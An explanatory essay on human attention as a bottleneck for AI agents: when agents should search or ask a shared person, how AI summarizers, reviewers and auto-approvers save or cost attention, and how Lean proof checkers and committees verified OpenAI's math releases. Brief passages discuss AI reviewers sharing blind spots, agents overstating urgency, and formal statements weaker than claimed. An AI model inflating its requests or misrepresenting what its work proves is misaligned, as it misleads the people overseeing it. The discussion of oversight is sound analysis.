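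The running example is a manager with several purchasing agents. Each agent has to choose a supplier but lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The missing requirement may be in earlier orders, and some of the agent's work, such as comparing prices, doesn't depend on it.

Time passes in equal periods. In each one, an agent can make one search or do one unit of other work. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent carries on, and it can withdraw the question if a search finds the answer first. The person is available in each period with probability a and can answer one question. A central controller makes all the choices so as to minimize the total of four costs:

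- w, the delay weight, for every period in which a task is unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for interrupting the person with a question
- η for the person's time in answering it

Searching becomes less promising as it fails. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

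p × α × (1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 21 percent chance, and after five failures, 2 percent.

For a single agent with no other work, Wang and colleagues prove that the best plan is to search until a certain number of failures, then ask. They call this number the asking threshold. After asking, the agent should keep searching in periods when the person is away as long as

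chance of success × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search means the person doesn't have to answer, and it avoids an expected wait of 1/a periods. Suppose an answer and each period of delay have a weight of 1, a search has a weight of 0.1, and the person is available half the time (a = 0.5). A success then saves 1 + 2 = 3, so another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3 percent. With the probabilities above, the agent should stop after five failures.

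How many failures an agent should allow before asking also depends on the penalty for interrupting. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits if the penalty is 1.5 or less. It should ask after one failure if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Why having other work can be a reason to ask

One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to put off asking, since it can keep busy. Wang and colleagues prove that it should sometimes ask sooner. Suppose delay, interrupting and answering each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, the person is available half the time, and there is a 50 percent chance that a single search will settle the matter. The expected total costs are:

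| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** |

An agent with no other work loses nothing by searching, and half the time the search spares the person a question. An agent with other work has to delay that work to search. If it asks instead, the answer may arrive while it is doing that work. The probability that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent.

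The difference in cost is small, and with these numbers the reversal occurs only when the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42 and 52.5 percent. But the broader tendency extends beyond this case. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the best expected number of human answers in at least 88 percent of the settings Wang and colleagues examined.

Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect. In the example, an agent that has other work and must stop searching once it asks will search first, at a cost of 3.60. If it can withdraw its question, it can safely ask early, which lowers the cost to 3.55 even though the person answers more often. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would prefer the arrangement with the higher cost in both cases.

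### How a third agent can reverse the order

In another example from Wang and colleagues, the person is always available, no agent has other work, and one search shows whether the records contain the answer. Searches and questions use very few resources, so nearly all the loss comes from delay.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
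| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the total expected cost is 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. The total expected cost is then 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first.

If the person answers A first, B searches and will probably fail, so the person has to answer B next while C waits. If the person answers B first, A searches and will probably succeed, which leaves the person free to answer C. Without C, nobody would benefit from that free time, so the urgent task should go first.

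Scores calculated for each task separately can't always give the right order, because A should come before B only when C is absent. Such scores can still work well in practice. In this example, leaving A first after C arrives raises the expected cost by only 4 percent.

### The price of sharing a person

Finding the exact best plan takes far too long with many agents, because each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations. Wang and colleagues approximate the best plan by solving the problem for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. Comparing these solutions shows how much worse two tasks go when they share one person instead of having one each.

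When only the person can supply the answers and neither task has other work left, this price is simple:

price of sharing = smaller delay weight ÷ availability

The task with the larger weight goes first, and the other waits an extra 1/a periods on average, where a is the fraction of time the person is available. If the weights are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two more periods, a weighted delay of 2. If the person is available only a quarter of the time, the weighted delay is 4. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, which would increase this delay for every pair of agents waiting on that employee.

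With more tasks, the weighted delays from all the pairs add up. For weights of 4, 2 and 1 and a person available half the time, the three pairs contribute 4, 2 and 2, a total of 8. The queue gives the same total, because the second task waits two extra periods at a weight of 2 and the third waits four at a weight of 1.

If agents can still search or have other work, adding up the pairs gives only an estimate. Wang and colleagues' method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, chooses the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost each period. They prove that it is optimal when at most two questions remain unsettled, and that its cost is at most twice the optimum when searching can no longer help.

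The price gives agents a reason to take each other's delays into account. An agent that considers only its own task will ask the person whenever searching for the answer isn't worth the effort. But when agents share a person, a successful search also lets another agent get its answer sooner, so more searches are worthwhile.

### How well the policy does

Wang and colleagues calculated the policy's cost in 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, varying the amount of other work, the person's availability, the cost of searching and its chance of success. They compared the policy with three standard rules for when to ask, and with a version that handles each agent's choices well but ignores the price of sharing.

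| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without the price of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Never search; ask about the most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once when other work runs out, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Never search; ask in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

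The savings of 18 to 31 percent over the standard rules are large, but little of the benefit comes from coordination. The version without coordination does almost as well on average, so with three or four agents, most of the benefit comes from each agent deciding sensibly between searching, working and asking. Coordination matters more as agents compete more for the person's time. In simulations, the saving from coordination rose from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48.

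The policy needs estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 0.74 percent of the optimum, though the cost in one case was 10.3 percent above it. Underestimating the person's availability hurt performance most, and in that scenario the version without the price of sharing did better on average.

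These calculations draw their cases from the model itself, so they show that the approximation is good but not that the model describes real work. Wang and colleagues also ran a case study in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out purchasing tasks. Each agent extracted prices from cluttered lists, calculated costs and chose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery requirement. The requirement was missing, and a search gave the agent six documents that might contain it. A script played the part of the person.

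The experiments used ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three settings and tied for the lowest in the fourth. When the person was always available and searching had a high cost, it asked every question immediately, as two of the other policies did. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching had a high cost, its cost was 11.2 percent lower than that of the version that ignored the cost of sharing. That version asked about all four tasks without searching, while the pairwise policy averaged 3.6 searches and three questions.

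The 11.2 percent average is imprecise because savings varied widely depending on when the person was available. The model predicted 9.4 percent, which makes a real advantage in this setting more believable. The agents made no mistakes in any of the 640 tasks, so the case study is a fair test of the order of questions but provides little evidence about what happens when agents misread a document.

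### Guesses, exaggeration and lost context

In the model, every answer is correct and every successful search finds the right requirement. Real directors sometimes misunderstand the question they are answering, and old records can be out of date. Agents in the model also never act on a guess. Suppose an answer would take an hour, the agent could guess right 80 percent of the time, and a wrong guess would waste two hours. Guessing would lose 24 minutes on average, while waiting would lose an hour, if someone notices when the guess is wrong.

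The controller also has accurate figures for how much harm each delay does. In practice, it would have to rely on reports from the agents or the people who wrote their instructions. If agents present every request as equally urgent, as the Anthropic engineer complained, ranking by urgency is useless. Exaggeration could be worse, especially if several teams' agents share one expert. In the example with weights of 4 and 1, a team that claimed a weight of 5 for the less urgent task would go first, and the actual loss from sharing the expert would rise from 2 to 8.

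One way to discourage this might be to give each task a budget of the person's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) evaluates how agents use such a budget and measures both the number of questions and the burden they impose. An agent that used its budget on trivial questions would have none left for an important one. The budget would have to be large enough for tasks that turn out to need more help than expected.

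The model also ignores the time needed to reload context, since every answer takes one period whichever task came before. Suppose each answer takes two minutes, but the director needs eight minutes to get back into a project. Answering two questions from one project and then one from another takes 22 minutes, while alternating between the projects takes 30. Always answering the most urgent question first could require so much switching that every agent waits longer.

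Finally, most people answer several questions in a session and then go away for a while, whereas the model assumes that a person's availability in one period is unrelated to the period before. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should have their questions ready when a session starts, because someone who has just become available will probably stay. An agent that expects to need a decision during the night should therefore ask for it before its director leaves in the evening, even if the agent could keep working for several more hours without an answer.

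## When an AI filter or reviewer saves its user attention

Even if every agent asks its questions before the director goes home, a pile of finished reports will be waiting the next morning. Some directors give part of that pile to other AI systems, which summarize reports, review code or approve routine actions. Herbert Simon's test for such a system, quoted in Conversable Economist, is whether it takes in more information "previously received by others" than it sends out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks."

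*Information and Attention* quotes Simon on two ways a system can save attention. It can store information that people would otherwise have to receive, or it can turn information into output that "demands fewer hours of attention than the input." The second saving is measured in time, so even a one-page summary doesn't save attention if it is so dense that it takes longer to understand than the report it replaces.

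### The test as a sum

Suppose a director receives 40 reports a day and needs 6 minutes to read each one, or 240 minutes in all. A filter writes a summary of every report that takes the director one minute to read, and it escalates 8 reports for the director to read in full. The director also reads a tenth of the other 32 as a spot check. The summaries take 40 minutes, the escalated reports 48 and the spot checks about 19, or about 107 minutes in total.

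In general, the attention needed with a filter is

N × [s + r × (e + c × (1 − e))]

where N is the number of reports, s is the minutes each summary takes, r is the minutes a full report takes, e is the share escalated, and c is the share of the rest that the director spot-checks. In the example this comes to 2.68 minutes per report instead of 6.

When reports take less time to read, the director may be tempted to order more of them. If their number triples to 120 a day, the total rises to 322 minutes, more than before the director had a filter. The saving disappears at about 90 reports a day. Tripling the reports may still be a good decision, because reading all 120 in full would take 720 minutes.

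| Arrangement | 40 reports a day | 120 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 240 minutes | 720 minutes |
| Summaries, escalations and spot checks | 107 minutes | 322 minutes |
| Escalations and spot checks only | 67 minutes | 202 minutes |

Dropping the summaries saves another 40 minutes, and the director could then handle three times as many reports in less time than the original 40 reports took. The director learns from many summaries only that a routine report was routine, even though summaries seem to be the part that saves attention. A designer who followed Simon's advice would drop most of them.

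The phrase "previously received by others" means that a filter saves only reading that someone was actually doing. If the director had been reading 10 of the 40 reports and ignoring the rest, the old total was 60 minutes, and the filter with summaries raises it to 107. Claims about time saved often compare a summary with a full reading that nobody would have done. A summarizer that cut the 424 hours of weekly reading in Anthropic's engineering and research to 40 would seem to save 384 hours, but it might add 40 hours of reading to someone's week.

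Spot checks show the director how often the filter passes something it should have escalated. The director in the example makes about 16 a week. If one in 20 of the passed reports has a serious flaw, and a full reading always reveals it, the director has a 56 percent chance of finding one in the first week and a 96 percent chance within four weeks. If only one in 500 has a flaw, the chance after four weeks is 12 percent. Checking a tenth of the passed reports is therefore enough to expose a filter that often misses serious flaws, but it is unlikely to reveal rare ones within four weeks.

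### Summaries, reviews and approvals

The dashboard that Long and colleagues tested is partly a summarizer, and it seemed to help developers more with keeping up with their agents than with judging the agents' work. Someone who reads only a summary also can't tell what it leaves out.

AI code reviewers can easily fail Simon's test. Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to review a change, and an AI reviewer adds six comments that take two minutes each to consider. If the engineer still reads the whole change, the review takes 42 minutes. The review may well be better, but the AI reviewer saves attention only if the engineer stops reading something. On the OpenAI team where agents do almost all the reviewing, a comment can go straight to the agent that wrote the code, without a person having to see it.

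An AI reviewer can also be valuable when it adds to people's work. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five turned out to be real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a calculation that its author had wondered about for some time. Nobody had planned to reread these papers, so each flag created new work. The results are good evidence that the flags were worth reading, but the number of mistakes the AI missed is unknown because nobody reread the papers it passed.

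Automatic approval does better on Simon's test because it produces almost no output. People already approve nearly all permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's figures. Suppose a user receives 100 requests a day and spends 15 seconds on each, or 25 minutes in total. If a system approves 90 and sends the other 10 to the user, the user can spend a minute on each of those 10, still save 15 minutes, and avoid 90 interruptions.

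Wrongly approving an action is riskier than writing a bad summary, because the action happens at once, whereas the original report is still available. But the alternative is often a tired person clicking "yes." If that person would stop a fifth of the harmful requests, a system that stops half of them is an improvement.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to the system Simon wanted. It takes a proof broken into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically, and it reports whether the proof passes. Such checkers were of limited use while people had to do the tedious translation into formal code, but AI systems now do it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who in 2013 announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument eventually filled more than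 500 pages, and it passed formal verification in November 2026.

A checker can save its user decades of reading. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the proof at about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used checker. At the five lines a minute assumed earlier for reading code, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 28 years to read it. Alpöge's accompanying note is four pages long, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026).

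Checkers also catch errors that human readers miss. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some of them without Lean code. It later had to retract three of those without Lean code because of a sign error.

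But the verdict applies only to the statement in the code. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from formalization expert Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, shows how that statement can be wrong. Two lines of Lean appear to express Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Users would soon notice this mistake, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised theorem is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass.

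Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a busy reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. At five lines a minute, reading those definitions takes nearly 19 hours, while reading all the code would take 833. Lean has saved 98 percent of the reading, which is a major success by Simon's standard, but the remaining 19 hours need an expert. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked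 the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a botched version would probably have been false.

### The Yang–Mills report

A committee of five physicists had to do this kind of checking when OpenAI gave it a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The committee wrote in its November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

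The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this, because a theorem that is too weak can still have a valid proof. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

The committee's statement of November 3 indicates that Douglas and colleagues were spending their time comparing the definitions and problem statements in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that OpenAI's written material ran to 1,147 pages. The checker spared five eminent people from verifying the steps, but they still needed weeks.

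The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A proof checker receives no information about who had an idea first. Another AI system may later fill this gap by searching the literature for earlier versions of an argument, but people would still have to agree on how much credit a borrowed idea deserves.

Understanding the proof takes attention too. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." Friedman would claim to know that OpenAI's results are true only after studying them. Many people don't need that kind of knowledge. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker form of one of the results in 2016, describes being too busy to look at OpenAI's write-up.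 Instead of reading it, Yuen presumed that it was correct, mentioning that there was supposedly a Lean version, but hadn't yet confirmed Lean's verdict.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think this is a disaster. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read it, criticized it and used it in their own work. They now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and predict that "the finite supply of human attention will lose the race" to separate good results from bad.

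Their complaint is strongest for the manuscripts that OpenAI had not verified at release, about half of the total, because readers had to sort those themselves. It is much weaker where a checker has accepted the proof and an expert has confirmed the statement. Other mathematicians can then build on the theorem without reading its proof, as they already do with long papers outside their own fields. Few people will understand the result, which is a real loss, but mathematicians will know that it is true.

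People who do want to understand a result face another problem, because the proof that Lean accepted may not be the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its written proof. Lean's acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but an expert can still check a particular translation. Translations have also improved quickly. Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks, from May 2026, was full of errors, while independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work that November.

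### Deutsch's objections

Karl Deutsch, Simon's critic on the 1971 panel, thought attention depended on memory more than Simon allowed. According to Caulfield, Deutsch described attention as a series of operations in which a person has to recognize what deserves attention, keep track of it, work out what it resembles, choose a response, carry it out, and learn from the result. Recognizing that something is strange requires a memory of what is normal, so a filter that spares people ordinary cases may leave them less able to recognize unusual ones.

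Simon had a partial answer, since storing information was one of the two ways a system could save attention. The director can still look up the 32 reports that the filter doesn't escalate, but has to know there is something to look for. *Cognition, Redundancy and Learning* (2022) draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that a message is useful only if it fits what its receiver has already learned, as a message in Chinese is useful only to someone who knows Chinese. People build up this knowledge slowly and with considerable effort. A director who has read only summaries for a year may see an odd phrase in one of them and not realize what it means.

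Spot checks can also help here. Reading three full reports a day, chosen at random, reminds the director what ordinary work looks like. A director who uses spot checks only to test the filter might stop once the filter has a good record, and lose this second benefit without noticing.

Memory can save attention too, if many people share it. Experts have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so a mathematician who reads a statement built on them can take them as given. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 further lines because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary concepts. Once experts have checked those lines, nobody else has to. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes the views of 32 mathematicians, recommends that subject experts guide the building of such libraries.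 In Deutsch's terms, this would be an investment in memory that reduces the attention each later theorem requires.

Deutsch also wanted redundancy. If every report passes through only one filter, any vital fact it drops is lost. Suppose the director adds a second filter, which reads the same 40 reports and escalates four that the first did not. The total rises from 107 minutes to 129, still far below 240. The second filter adds little to the director's time because machines do most of the extra reading.

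The Yang–Mills committee was a single filter of the kind Deutsch distrusted, though a human one. It withheld OpenAI's material while checking it, and Lausson describes the pressure from mathematicians to publish. The committee defended a short delay, arguing that readers would then get the proof together with an account of its shortcomings. But it concluded that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, and on November 25 it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. More people can now find errors that the five experts might miss, but this redundancy takes up human time, because the extra readers will be studying material that may have problems nobody has yet identified.

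### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

A second filter helps only if it catches problems the first one misses. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI is a "tempting shortcut." Their warning therefore applies more strongly the more the systems' errors overlap.

Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, two reviewers together miss 4 percent. Now suppose that one error in ten is invisible to every AI reviewer, perhaps because they all learned the same misconception, and that their other misses are unrelated. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent, but the combined results are very different:

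| Reviewers | Errors missed if misses are unrelated | Errors missed if one in ten is invisible to all AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 20% | 20% |
| Two AIs | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three AIs | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Two AIs and a person who catches 40% | 2.4% | 6.7% |

If the AI reviewers share blind spots, the third adds almost nothing. A person who catches only 40 percent of errors, far fewer than any of the AIs, adds much more as long as the person's misses are unrelated to theirs. Individual scores are therefore a poor guide to choosing a second reviewer. The person's advantage shrinks if reading the AI's verdict first influences their own.

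Some evidence suggests that the overlap is far from complete. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier that examined 11 OpenAI preprints and found nontrivial mistakes in all of them. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts might have needed considerable effort to find them. So a separate AI check can catch a lot that the first one misses. But the verifier ran on leading commercial models, and its success may have come more from a better procedure than from a different model. A comparison that changed only one of these at a time would be more informative. The result also doesn't show how many mistakes both systems missed, which is what worries Catalini and colleagues.

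Adding agents isn't a reliable way to get an independent opinion. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude from a literature review that multi-agent systems bring specialization but also extra cost and correlated failures. They cite work in which debating agents drifted from the original problem, and comparisons suggesting that some of the gains may come from extra compute rather than teamwork. They recommend checking results against evidence outside the model's own account. To find out whether an agent refunded a customer, for example, a reviewer should check the customer's balance rather than the agent's report, even if a second agent found the report convincing.

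Proof checkers are effective partly because they provide this kind of outside evidence. Lean applies fixed rules and has never learned from the text that trained the AI models, so there is no reason to expect it to share their misconceptions about a step in a proof. It can have faults of its own, and Buzzard's post mentions a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. But an AI system usually writes the formal statement as well as the proof, and if another AI system confirms that the statement matches the paper, both could misread the paper in the same way. In September 2025, Auguste Poiroux explained in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that the developers of an AI formalizer had checked its critical statements by hand. Fourteen months later, after enormous progress in AI mathematics, the Yang–Mills committee was also checking critical statements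 by hand.

### Delegating the reading and delegating the goals

Even a perfect filter would not have satisfied OpenAI's critics in mathematics. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce the 722 manuscripts. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." According to the association, an advisory group on mathematics and AI had said that companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models. Better summaries and checks would have made the manuscripts easier to deal with, but would not have given mathematicians a say in which problems OpenAI chose.

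Many mathematicians see that choice as the part of their work that should remain. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* concludes that if all the present faults of AI systems were fixed, the mathematician's main role would be judgment, such as deciding which questions to ask. Participants at the Harvard summit also wanted humans to shape the field's direction. Mathematicians have an obvious interest in saying so, and AI systems can propose good questions too. An AI system could probably even learn from the engineers' past decisions how to rank the tickets that OpenAI's agents file, but it would then be applying a standard that the engineers had set.

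The two kinds of delegation overlap. A filter that picks 8 reports out of 40 needs a rule about what is important, and whoever writes that rule is also setting a goal. If the rule is to escalate only reports involving more than $10,000, the director may never learn that dozens of customers are angry about small charges, and so may never make it a goal to satisfy them. The director should choose the rule personally and use the spot checks to look for important reports it leaves out.

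A filter also can't understand something on its user's behalf or take responsibility for it. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, which *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* cites, place primary responsibility for correctness on the author. OpenAI's manuscripts named only the company, so no individual publicly vouched for them. A person who puts their name to agents' work can rely on filters for most of it, but has to spend enough time on the work to know what they are vouching for.

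Reading reports takes time the director also needs for choosing goals and thinking about whether the agents are doing anything worthwhile. If the director has 300 minutes a day and receives 40 reports, reading them all leaves an hour for that other work. The filter raises this to more than three hours. Even with the filter, the director is back to an hour at 90 reports a day, and at 120 the reading takes more than the 300 minutes available.
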